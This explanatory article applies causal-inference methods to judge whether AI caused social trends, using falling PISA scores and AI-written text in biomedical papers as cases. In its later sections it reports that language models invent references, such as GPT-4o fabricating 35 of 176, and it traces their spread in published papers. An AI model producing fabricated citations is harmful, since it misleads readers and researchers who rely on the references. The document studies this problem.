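# How to tell whether AI is behind an unexplained change in society

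## What it means to say that AI caused a trend

Attributing a social trend to artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how the trend would have gone without AI. This is a problem in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with "what if" questions. Most of its tools come from epidemiology and economics, where researchers have long had to judge how a law or a pollutant affects a whole population. AI here covers language models such as ChatGPT, the feed algorithms that select and order the posts each social media user sees, and simple programs that do little more than alert someone making a decision.

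The question usually arises when a national statistic moves in the same years that AI use rose, and so many other things changed that nobody can pick out the cause by looking. School results are a current example. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, which 760,000 students took in the 2025 round. The OECD (2026) reported that average scores in its member countries fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics between 2015 and 2025, where about 20 points correspond to a year of schooling. Students who drafted their writing assignments with AI did worse than those who did not. In science, students who never or almost never used AI this way scored 509 and those who did so daily scored 481, according to Peoples Gazette (2026), a Nigerian newspaper.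 Headlines followed, such as The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

The headline is accurate but easy to misread as an explanation of the decline. The dates count against that explanation. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts the peak in reading scores at around 2012, ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Much else changed in the meantime. The share of fourth-grade students who missed school at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023, and the share of class time teachers spent keeping order rose from 13% in 2018 to 16% in 2024. Pandemic school closures, the most popular alternative explanation, do not fit neatly either. Sweden kept its schools open in spring 2020 and its reading score later dropped by about 21 points, while Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and saw no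 significant change. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, says in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* that "the data do not give us the answer" to why performance is falling.

### Two questions

Asking what AI use does to a student's reading is different from asking how much of the 28-point fall is due to AI. In *Causality and Statistical Learning* (2010), the statistician Andrew Gelman calls questions about the effects of a given cause "forward" and questions about what produced a given outcome "reverse". He traces the distinction to John Stuart Mill in 1843. Gelman thinks reverse questions are often more interesting and perhaps motivate most social science, but that researchers can answer only forward ones. People who attempt a reverse question tend to answer several forward ones and add up the results. In *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of open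 problems in causal inference, Cinelli, Feller and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied the effects of chosen causes, despite wide interest in how much of an outcome to attribute to each cause.

Suppose for the moment that AI affects only the people who use it. Then its contribution to a national average is roughly

effect per user × rise in the share of people who use it.

How much AI changes a national average depends on how strongly it affects each person and how many people it affects. PISA scores allow a rough check. Suppose, generously, that AI caused the whole 28-point gap in science between daily users and non-users. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that about one student in five uses AI for schoolwork almost daily. The average science score should then have dropped by about a fifth of 28, or between 5 and 6 points, as chatbots spread, even without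 counting any effect on lighter users. But the average was flat between 2022 and 2025.

Something else may have raised science scores by the same amount. A simpler explanation is that much of the gap comes from which students use AI to draft text, since those who struggle with writing have more reason to use it. Earlier attainment would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects both exposure to AI and the outcome and so can make AI look like the cause. The same chapter also reports that students who used AI weekly to help them learn scored about as well as non-users, which is hard to reconcile with AI use in itself lowering scores by 28 points.

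Other changes that coincide with a trend don't rule out AI as its cause, because AI may well have caused some of them. The Star mentions a study of 27,000 Chinese students in which using AI reduced the time they spent on homework and led to significantly worse exam results. Homework time in OECD countries fell by 11% between 2022 and 2025. If AI caused part of that fall, an analyst who adjusted for homework time as though it were a rival explanation would subtract part of AI's effect.

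The shares of a trend attributed to different causes need not add up to 100%, because two causes can each be necessary for the same outcome. This difficulty matters in explaining the trend in US life expectancy. For harm to individuals, such as suicide after heavy chatbot use, epidemiologists estimate the attributable fraction, which is the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure.

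### Baseline and excess

Both questions depend on a quantity that nobody can observe. Let Y(1) be the outcome with AI, and Y(0) the outcome for the same person or country, in the same year, without it. The effect of AI is Y(1) − Y(0), but we can observe only one of the two. The statistician Paul Holland called this "the fundamental problem of causal inference". Researchers therefore estimate the missing Y(0). This estimate is the counterfactual baseline, and the excess is the observed value minus the baseline. Cinelli and colleagues stress that the assumptions behind any such estimate are inherently untestable and rest on knowledge of the subject.

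The excess fall in reading scores depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The OECD puts the fall between 2018 and 2025 at 25 points, about 14 of them after 2022, so scores fell roughly 11 points from 2018 to 2022. They fell roughly 3 points from 2015 to 2018. These rounded figures give three possible baselines for 2025, each with a quite different excess.

| Baseline for 2022–2025 | Expected change | Observed change | Excess |
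|---|---|---|---|
| Scores stay at their 2022 level | 0 | −14 | −14 |
| Scores keep falling as in 2015–2018 (about 1 point a year) | −3 | −14 | −11 |
| Scores keep falling as in 2018–2022 (about 2.75 points a year) | −8 | −14 | −6 |

The steepest baseline includes the pandemic years, which is a reason to distrust it. If we expected schools to recover after the pandemic, the baseline would be above the 2022 level and the excess would be larger than 14 points. Whichever baseline we use, the excess reflects everything that went differently after 2022, and AI is one of several possible causes.

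"Without AI" also needs to be defined. A world without chatbots still has smartphones and feed algorithms, so it differs from a world without feed algorithms. Until the person claiming that AI caused a trend specifies which AI they mean and what they are comparing it with, Y(0) is undefined, and so is the size of the effect.

### Four ways to build a baseline

The cheapest source of a baseline is the past. An interrupted time series is a test of whether a series departs from its earlier path at a known date. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, work through the Italian ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005, using 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events. A regression for this purpose has the form

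Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂X + β₃(t − t₀)X

where t counts the months, t₀ is the month the ban began, and X is 0 before the ban and 1 after it. The coefficient β₁ is the earlier slope, β₂ a sudden jump and β₃ a change of slope. The baseline is the first two terms carried forward past t₀. Earlier evidence suggested that the acute risk from smoke fades quickly, so the model for the Italian data allows a jump and leaves out the change of slope. Admissions came out 11% below the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 14%, and adjusting for the seasons hardly altered the estimate.

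The design assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else affected the outcome at the same time. In Italy, for instance, hospitals had been adopting a new test for coronary events since 2000. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend the method for interventions with a clear start and outcomes that respond quickly, which excludes lung cancer because its delay is long and variable. They also tell researchers to decide beforehand whether they expect a jump, a change in slope or a delayed effect, because researchers who decide after seeing the data will mistake noise for an effect.

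AI fits these conditions poorly because people took up chatbots over several years, many of the feared outcomes are slow, and PISA provides one data point every three or four years. The evidence is stronger if there is a comparison group, or if AI was introduced at different times in different places. It is strongest if AI is also withdrawn, since an effect that reverses when its cause is removed is hard to attribute to coincidence.

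A natural experiment is an event, such as a ban, outage or staged release, that changes exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The classic example is John Snow's work on cholera in the 1850s, in which he recorded where cases occurred in relation to the pumps that supplied drinking water. For AI, *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) suggests watching for changes in a platform's safety filters and for new regulation. The method assumes that the reasons for the event are unrelated to the outcome and that the event affects the outcome only by changing exposure. New York City, for example, has banned AI tools in elementary and middle schools. If officials acted because they saw scores slipping, comparing the city's pupils with pupils elsewhere could mislead, because the reason for the ban is tied to the outcome. A chatbot outage avoids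 this problem because it is not timed in response to exam results, but it is usually short and can reveal only effects that appear quickly.

Difference-in-differences adds a second group that was not exposed, and estimates the effect as the exposed group's change minus the unexposed group's change over the same period. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025), a paper on modelling people's life histories, illustrates the method with the most famous case. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992, and the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food employment there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania, in February and again in November. They used Pennsylvania's change to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise.

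In a hypothetical example, an outcome stands at 100 in regions where people use a new AI system heavily and at 80 in regions where they do not use it.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed regions | 100 | 112 | +12 |
| Unexposed regions | 80 | 88 | +8 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +4 |

The baseline for the exposed regions is 100 + 8 = 108, so the excess is 4. The 20-point gap at the start doesn't bias this estimate, because each group is compared with its own starting point. But the estimate is right only if both groups would otherwise have risen by the same amount, an assumption called "parallel trends". If the exposed regions are booming cities that would have reached 112 anyway, the true effect is zero.

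"The same amount" can mean the same number of points or the same percentage. The unexposed regions grew by 8 points, or 10%. If the exposed regions would also have grown by 10% without AI, they would have reached 110, and the effect is 2 points. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) notes that trends parallel on one scale are typically not parallel on another, so in most applications the estimate changes with the scale. The four numbers in the table aren't enough to determine which scale is right.

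Researchers usually defend the parallel trends assumption by showing that the two groups moved together in earlier years. This is weaker evidence than people tend to think. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) describes parallel earlier trends as neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption, and *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) notes that trends can run parallel before the event and diverge after it. If a factory closes in the exposed regions in the month the AI system arrives, the estimate will be wrong even if the earlier trends matched perfectly, because it will include the effects of the closure.

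Researchers use synthetic control when no single unexposed place is similar enough to the exposed one to serve as a comparison. They use a weighted average of several unexposed places as the baseline instead. Suppose the exposed region stands at 100 on some measure, and two unexposed regions stand at 80 and 120. Weighting the two equally gives an average of 100. If that average also followed the exposed region's ups and downs over the previous ten years, it is a reasonable estimate of how the region would have changed without the exposure. If the two unexposed regions then move to 88 and 130, the average rises to 109. An exposed region that has reached 112 is therefore 3 above the baseline. In real studies, an algorithm weights a larger pool of places so that the average matches the exposed region's earlier record as closely as possible.

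The method assumes that if a mix of places matched the exposed place before AI arrived, it would have kept matching without AI, and that the places in the mix are unexposed. A long record makes the first assumption more believable, because a mix is less likely to track ten years of ups and downs by luck than two years. The second assumption is harder to meet, because fewer and fewer places are without AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

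### Exposure without use

Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on air pollution, which separates the concentration of a pollutant in a city's air from the dose a resident breathes in. Personal exposure to AI is a person's own use of an AI system. In a 2025 survey of 1,163 US adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Ambient exposure is the effect of AI on people through feeds, institutions and other people, whether or not they use it. For example, an algorithm may decide the insurance claim of someone who has never opened ChatGPT, or set how long they wait in an emergency department.

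AI can affect even people who don't use it, so their scores don't show what scores would be in a world without AI. Suppose AI lowers everyone's score on some measure by 3 points, through changes to teaching and feeds, and lowers users' scores by another 2. A comparison of users with non-users would find only the 2-point difference. If half the population uses AI, the national average falls by 4 points (3 plus half of 2), but a researcher who multiplies the 2-point difference by the share of users would estimate a fall of 1 point. The study could correctly measure the effect of personal use and still miss three quarters of AI's contribution to the trend.

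A related problem is interference, in which one person's exposure changes another person's outcome and so contaminates the comparison group. Feed algorithms cause interference because they are designed to learn from what everyone clicks, so one user's habits alter what that user's friends see. Cinelli and colleagues consider interference the norm in social settings, and give the example of tutoring some students in a class, which may affect classmates who get no tutoring. Digital devices provide another example. In PISA, more than one in four students said that devices distracted their classmates in most or every science lesson, and students with distracted classmates did less well.

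Interference can bias an estimate in either direction. In the regional example, suppose 3 of the 8 points of growth in the unexposed regions came from AI content that crossed the border. Growth without AI would then have been 5 points, and the effect in the exposed regions would be 7 points rather than 4. But if the system drew customers away from the unexposed regions and held their growth down, subtracting that growth would overstate the effect. The same overstatement occurs when an online rental company tests a new feature on some properties, because renters switch to those properties from the comparison group.

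The exposure also keeps changing. A chatbot adapts to its user, so two people who both report "daily use" have had different treatments. Companies also update their models between surveys. Parikh and colleagues point out that the most rigorous experiments used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so a finding of harm or no harm from a 2023 chatbot does not carry over to its 2026 successor.

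Better data would help with some of this. Most of what researchers know about AI use comes from platforms' logs, which cover only active users. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking using data only from people who buy cigarettes. As of April 2026, they knew of no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health outcomes.

### The Carnegie workshop

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, brought together sixteen people who either investigate abuses of generative AI or have experience in measuring change, and asked them how anyone could measure what the technology does to society. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, report four questions that any serious attempt has to answer:

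1. Which detection methods can reliably indicate that AI generated a piece of content?
2. What is the baseline against which the study will measure change?
3. Is the system complex and sprawling, or more controlled, with fewer inputs that an outsider can observe?
4. What else influences the system, and how can the study account for it?

They also reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Just over a third included the fear that it would undermine democratic decision-making. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine were one-off lab studies that tested, for instance, whether people could tell AI text from human text, or whether AI content affected their memory. The review is now nearly two years old and covers one field. Still, nine out of 86 is low for a literature with so many confident predictions, and lab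 studies like these address only the forward question, over a short period. Parikh and colleagues liken such experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal.

A hospital that logs every use of AI in diagnosis is a promising place to start, because the same records contain the patients' outcomes. Financial scams can be studied too, since authorities counted losses before generative AI arrived. Trust in science is much harder to study. Lai and colleagues conclude that even the narrow worry about fabricated academic papers requires baselines for both how many unreliable papers journals rejected or retracted in the past and what the public thought of science.

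The case that AI affected PISA scores is weak on all four questions. The evidence of AI use comes from students' own reports, the baseline was already falling, school systems are large and varied, and other influences take up several pages of the OECD's own analysis. The case is much stronger for biomedical abstracts, because counting the words that suddenly became more frequent than expected both detects AI use and provides a baseline.

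### How far evidence should move belief

One study is unlikely to settle a case like this, so it helps to have a rule for how much each finding should count. We can start with the odds, before looking at the evidence, that AI contributed substantially to the trend. We then update those odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if AI did contribute substantially, divided by the probability of seeing it if AI did not.

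Suppose the prior odds that AI is a cause are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. Researchers then learn that the trend began when AI use took off, a match that is three times as likely if AI is a cause as if it is not. The odds become 3 to 99, and the probability is 3/102, or about 3%. Next, a researcher finds a fingerprint, a detailed pattern in the data that the suspected cause would produce and rival causes would not. Suppose this pattern is fifty times as likely if AI is a cause, and is independent of the start date. The odds rise to 150 to 99, and the probability to 150/249, or about 60%.

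These inputs are illustrative and nobody has measured them, but the answer depends heavily on them. With a prior of 10% instead of 1%, the same two findings lead to 94%. With the prior still at 1% but a fingerprint only ten times more likely if AI is the cause, they lead to 23%. People who disagree about a case can still use the calculation to find out whether they disagree about the prior or the evidence.

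A matching date is weak evidence that AI caused a trend, because it fits everything else that began in the same year. It is weaker still if someone searched a hundred statistics for one that turned in 2023. An exposure gradient, a pattern in which groups with more exposure show a larger effect, can be stronger evidence, depending on how many rival explanations would produce the same gradient. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among advantaged students in OECD countries and by only 4 among disadvantaged ones. Better-educated adults in the US use AI more, so if the same is true of their children, this is roughly the pattern we would expect from an AI effect. But advantaged students may also have had more of a reading habit to lose, whether to phones or something else. Without figures on AI use by family background, the gradient should not change anyone's estimate much.

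Multiplying the ratios is valid only when each finding adds new information. A second statistic that also changed direction in 2023 mostly repeats the first, so multiplying by three again counts one coincidence twice. Evidence against AI's involvement works the same way, but with a ratio below one. A finding five times as likely if AI played no part would lower the 60% to 23%.

The claim also has to stay the same throughout. The decline before 2022 hardly counts against the claim that AI contributed something to the fall in reading. But the claim that chatbots caused most of the fall since 2015 could be true only if scores would otherwise have recovered after the pandemic, because about half of the 28-point drop happened before ChatGPT existed.

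## AI-written text in biomedical papers

Researchers have established from word counts alone that AI changed the text of biomedical papers. Authors rarely disclose that they used AI. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) cites a search of two large indexes that found fewer than 500 papers from 2023 acknowledging help from generative AI. Software that checks individual documents for AI text is unreliable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports a test in which seven popular detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Counting words across millions of papers avoids this problem because it estimates how many papers contain AI-written text without having to identify which ones.

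### Excess words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) applies the method of excess-mortality studies to words. Those studies measured the toll of Covid-19 by comparing deaths during the pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues took 15.1 million English abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word.

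The researchers projected the share of abstracts expected to contain each word in 2024 from its shares in 2021 and 2022. They skipped 2023 because AI might already have affected that year's abstracts. A word that appeared in 1% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022 would have an expected share of 1.3% in 2024. If a word had been declining, they held the projection at its 2022 level. This makes the baseline a little too high for declining words, so the method is more likely to miss a real excess than to produce a false one.

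In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in almost 14 times as many. Common words already appear in too many abstracts to increase by such large multiples, but they also became more frequent than expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", for example, was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected.

Two years of data is a weak basis for a projection, and some words will exceed any forecast by chance. Kobak and colleagues therefore ran the same calculation for every year back to 2013. Rare words sometimes jumped ("zika" reached 40 times its expected share in 2017), but between 2013 and 2019 no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. There were 190 excess words in 2021, during the pandemic, and 454 in 2024. Some are forms of the same word, such as "delve" and "delving", but merging them leaves 180 for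 2021 and 343 for 2024.

### Why the kind of word matters

The 454 excess words in 2024 show that scientific writing changed a lot. To find out how, Kobak and colleagues sorted the 900 excess words from all years into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "notably", without looking at the year each word came from. The Covid vocabulary was almost entirely content words, and content words were mostly nouns. In 2024, 379 of the 454 excess words were style words, and 66% of those style words were verbs and 14% were adjectives.

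This is a fingerprint in the sense of the previous section. An epidemic or a new laboratory technique introduces new nouns, but it gives cancer researchers and dentists no shared reason to start writing "underscores". Ordinary changes in style do spread across subjects, but they tend to be slow. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, where use of the passive voice fell by almost half and authors mentioned themselves about twice as often. Most of the measures had been moving in the same direction since long before ChatGPT, so simply comparing papers from before and after 2022 would have led us to attribute existing trends to AI.

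The word pattern in published abstracts also matches the text that language models produce when researchers test them directly. Liang and colleagues had earlier generated AI text and found that the models overused "pivotal", "intricate", "showcasing" and "realm". All four words are also on the list that Kobak and colleagues compiled from published abstracts alone.

Another possibility is that the database changed. If an index starts to include the full text of more papers, every word will seem to become more common. Gray guarded against this by using colour words as a control. He searched the full text of papers in Dimensions, a database that covers all disciplines, and projected the 2024 counts from the fastest yearly growth up to 2022. The number of papers containing at least two of eight AI-favoured words exceeded its projection by about 730,000, or 12% of the year's output. The number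 containing at least two of "red", "blue" and "yellow" fell just short of its projection.

The marker words also began to appear together. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) found that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" in the full text of papers rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. We'd expect this if one tool were supplying both words to the same authors.

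### From excess words to a share of papers

If AI accounts for the extra appearances of "potential", at least 5.2% of abstracts in 2024 went through a language model. Combining words raises this minimum, because an abstract without "potential" may contain "crucial". Kobak and colleagues built two non-overlapping sets, one of 291 rare words and one of ten common words. The share of abstracts containing at least one of the rare words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For the common words, it was 13.4 points higher. They averaged the two figures to get a minimum of 13.5%, or at least 200,000 papers a year.

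The true figure had to be higher, since AI doesn't put a marker word into every abstract it edits. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from a formula for the share of texts that contain a given word:

q = (1 − β)p_human + βp_LLM

Here q is the observed share of all texts containing the word, β is the share of texts that AI helped to write, and p_human and p_LLM are the shares containing the word among texts written without AI and with it. Solving for β gives

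β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human).

Word counts from before ChatGPT provide an estimate of p_human. Nobody can observe p_LLM, because nobody knows which texts AI edited. Some researchers, including Liang, estimate it by asking a language model to write or revise sample texts, but the answer can depend on the model and the instructions. Two studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 came out at 18% and 35%. Holzwarth and colleagues use only the fact that p_LLM can't exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as it can be, and so gives a minimum:

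β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human).

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts. A straight line through the 60 months from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%, so 67% of abstracts would have lacked the word without AI. Even if AI added "these" to every such abstract it edited, it must have edited about a quarter of them (0.17/0.67 ≈ 0.25) to account for the extra 17 points.

Holzwarth and colleagues need a broad set of words to bring the minimum close to the true value. If nearly every AI-edited text contains at least one of the words, p_LLM is close to 1, and assuming that it equals 1 introduces little error. But if the set is too broad, nearly every human text contains one as well, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. The researchers tried a range of sets drawn from the 379 style words, discarded those with large statistical errors and kept the one with the highest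 minimum.

They applied this to 1.19 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical papers, dated 2017 to 2025.

| Share showing signs of AI writing | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Random 255-word passages from full papers | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

The estimate for abstracts in 2024 is more than twice the earlier 13.5%. The new method explains much of the difference, though the two collections of papers aren't identical.

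The 89% includes every paper in which AI edited any part enough to leave a trace, so authors may have written most of the text themselves. The passages give a better idea of how much text AI touched. In December 2025, 68% of passages of this length from discussion sections showed signs of AI, compared with 32% of those from methods sections.

### Testing the estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. They generated 100,000 artificial texts a year with 500 marker words, set the share of AI texts to values from 0 to 100%, and recovered it to within two percentage points every time. This shows that the arithmetic works but not that the baseline is right, because they gave the method the correct human word frequencies instead of making it predict them. They also assigned AI use to texts at random, which is not how authors took it up.

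In 2025 the estimated share of papers with signs of AI writing was 85% for South Korea, 82% for China and 28% for the UK. It was 37% for all countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for the rest of the world. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that vocabulary became more complex and sentence structure simpler in 21.4 million abstracts from many disciplines, most of all among authors whose own languages are least like English. These authors have the most to gain from a tool that corrects their English, so the pattern supports an AI cause. It is weaker evidence about who uses AI most because, as Kobak and colleagues point out, native speakers may use it just as often and be better at deleting the phrases that sound wrong.

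Dividing by 1 − p_human assumes that authors who took up AI would otherwise have used the marker words as often as everyone else. Judging by the same country figures, they would probably have used them less. In 2022, words from a fixed set of 251 appeared in 79% of papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority and in 92% of papers from the others. When the authors who adopt AI are the ones who previously lacked the words, each adoption adds more papers with marker words than the formula assumes, so the estimate is too high. For this set of words, the estimate for all papers in 2025 is 68%. Weighting the separate estimates for the two groups of countries by their number of papers gives about 61%. The weights are approximate, but the difference suggests that the headline figures are somewhat inflated and are not strict minimums. The plain gap, q − p_human, doesn't have this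 problem.

Surveys provide a check that doesn't depend on word counts. In mid-2023, 22% of 2,165 PubMed authors reported using AI to write or edit manuscripts, close to the estimate of 19% of full papers for that year. In mid-2025, a survey by the publisher Wiley found that over 70% of respondents used AI for help with writing, compared with an estimate of 77% of papers. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a paper has several authors and only one needs to use AI to leave a trace, and because some people won't admit to using it. Still, the surveys make it hard to believe that the true figure for papers in 2025 was, say, 20%.

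### A baseline that ages

The estimates for 2025 assume that people writing without AI still choose words as they did before 2023, apart from a steady trend. But those people have now read a lot of AI text, and there is good evidence that readers pick up its vocabulary.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for words that language models use more than people do. They studied speech because speakers can't paste in a chatbot's sentences. A later version covers 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted conversation. For each word, the researchers built a baseline, called a synthetic control, from other words that language models use about as often as people do. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this baseline 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95%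 confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words most overused by the models, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. They had instructed the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The researchers tested participants only minutes after the game, so they didn't measure how long the habit lasts.

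People also learn to avoid these words. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked abstracts on arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication. "Delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT, while "significant", a less conspicuous favourite, kept rising. The decline began before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, so the new model can't have started it. In podcasts, "delve" later fell below its pre-ChatGPT baseline. OpenAI's newer models also use it less, so a list of marker words compiled in 2024 will slowly go out of date even if authors don't avoid them.

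Whether people copy words from AI matters very little for the claim that AI changed biomedical writing. Copying raised "delve" in speech by less than half, while "delves" in abstracts reached 28 times its expected share. Speech and abstracts differ, but copying would have to be vastly stronger in writing to account for the gap.

The estimated share of AI-assisted papers is much more sensitive to how often people would use these words without AI. In 2025, 95% of papers in PubMed Central contained at least one of the 251 words, and the estimate of 68% implies that about 84% would have done so without AI. If people writing without AI had picked up enough of the vocabulary to raise that baseline to 90%, the estimate would fall to (0.95 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90), or 50%. If they had instead avoided the words and lowered the baseline to 80%, the estimate would rise to 75%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge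 the problem and believe that human vocabulary changes less and more slowly than directly edited text. That's plausible, but it will become less so each year. A sample of recent scientific prose written under supervision, without AI, would provide a new baseline.

Copied words, which authors pick up through everyday exposure to AI's vocabulary, distort the baseline when we estimate how many papers AI edited. They should still count when we estimate how much AI changed the language of science, because this exposure is one way AI changes it.

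### Whether papers got worse

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, trained a classifier to tell original abstracts from AI-rewritten ones and applied it to 69,209 papers in health informatics. Over equal periods after publication, papers classed as AI-assisted were not consistently cited more or less than the others. They also appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor. These results count against treating AI use as a sign of bad science, but they don't show that AI is harmless, because citations measure attention more than quality and authors who use AI differ from those who don't.

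AI may do damage even if no single paper gets worse. According to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), complex writing used to go with better results in peer review, but among AI-assisted manuscripts it goes with worse ones. Editors who relied on good prose to pick out promising work have lost a useful but imperfect clue.

To show that AI lowered the quality of papers, researchers need an error they can check, a record of how common it was before ChatGPT, and evidence other than timing that connects it to AI. Fabricated references come closest to meeting these requirements. Language models are known to invent them. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o made up 35 of the 176 references it supplied for literature reviews on mental health. The rate was 6% for depression and nearly 30%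 for two less familiar conditions, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for fabricated references in 2.5 million papers from four archives, including PubMed Central. They looked up the titles of 111 million references in scholarly databases and on Google Scholar. Even before ChatGPT, some titles failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they used that earlier failure rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess in PubMed Central was 0.27% of references, or about 8,140 a month. They estimate nearly 147,000 fabricated references across all four archives in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

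Several findings link the increase to AI. On arXiv, fields with more AI-style writing had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers with more of it. The fabricated references also tended to list fewer authors than real ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten language models, found the same tendency in references that the models had invented. Ordinary typing errors would not shorten the author lists. Most of this evidence comes from arXiv, though, which has little biomedical research, so applying it to medicine means assuming that the same pattern holds there.

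AI-favoured words began to spread in early 2023, but fabricated references rose most steeply from mid-2024. If AI caused both changes, the delay needs an explanation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that by mid-2024 authors were using newer tools that search for literature and compile references. This may well be right, but they proposed it after seeing the curve, so the timing is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it.

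The delay, at least, is real, since it also appears in a separate audit that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led for *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that the monthly rate was flat throughout 2023 and rose sharply from mid-2024.

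The direction of the trend is well established, but its size is uncertain because the two studies' figures differ widely. Topaz's group found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of papers, about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for a single month. One likely reason is that Topaz's audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology reports, and fabricated references may well lack one.

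Topaz's group also said that they could not determine the cause from their data, and named paper mills and deliberate misconduct as alternatives to careless use of AI. Paper mills are businesses that sell fake papers and authorships. If they were responsible for most of the increase, we might expect a small number of papers full of invented references. One paper in the audit did have 18 fakes among 30 references, but Zhao and colleagues found that such papers contributed little. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which at least half the references matched nothing rose by only 0.018 percentage points, while the share in which up to a tenth matched nothing rose by 1.43 points. This looks more like many authors each accepting one or two bad suggestions from AI. Both explanations could also be true, since a paper mill that uses AI could produce the same pattern.

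AI could also lower average quality by changing who publishes most. In PubMed Central, senior authors whose papers had fabricated references had published 27% less before 2023 than comparable authors, but their output has since grown about a third faster. If AI helps less careful researchers write more papers, the average paper gets worse even though nobody's own work does.

Fabricated references show that AI added a new kind of error to the literature, but they reveal little about whether the findings are true. A real reference that doesn't support the claim attached to it may mislead readers more. That problem is much older. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gathered 46 studies of it, covering 32,000 quotations. Zhao and colleagues note that no reliable automatic method exists for detecting it, so nobody can yet plot any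 excess since 2022.

### Why retractions are a poor guide

Retractions seem to be a more direct measure of bad science, but they began rising long before ChatGPT. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports 41 retractions in 2000 and names paper mills as a major factor in the recent increase. Journals retracted more than 6,000 articles in 2022 and more than 10,000 in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. Growth in the number of papers doesn't explain the rise either. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the retraction rate rose significantly between 1999 and 2019 in 16 of 18 categories of disease.

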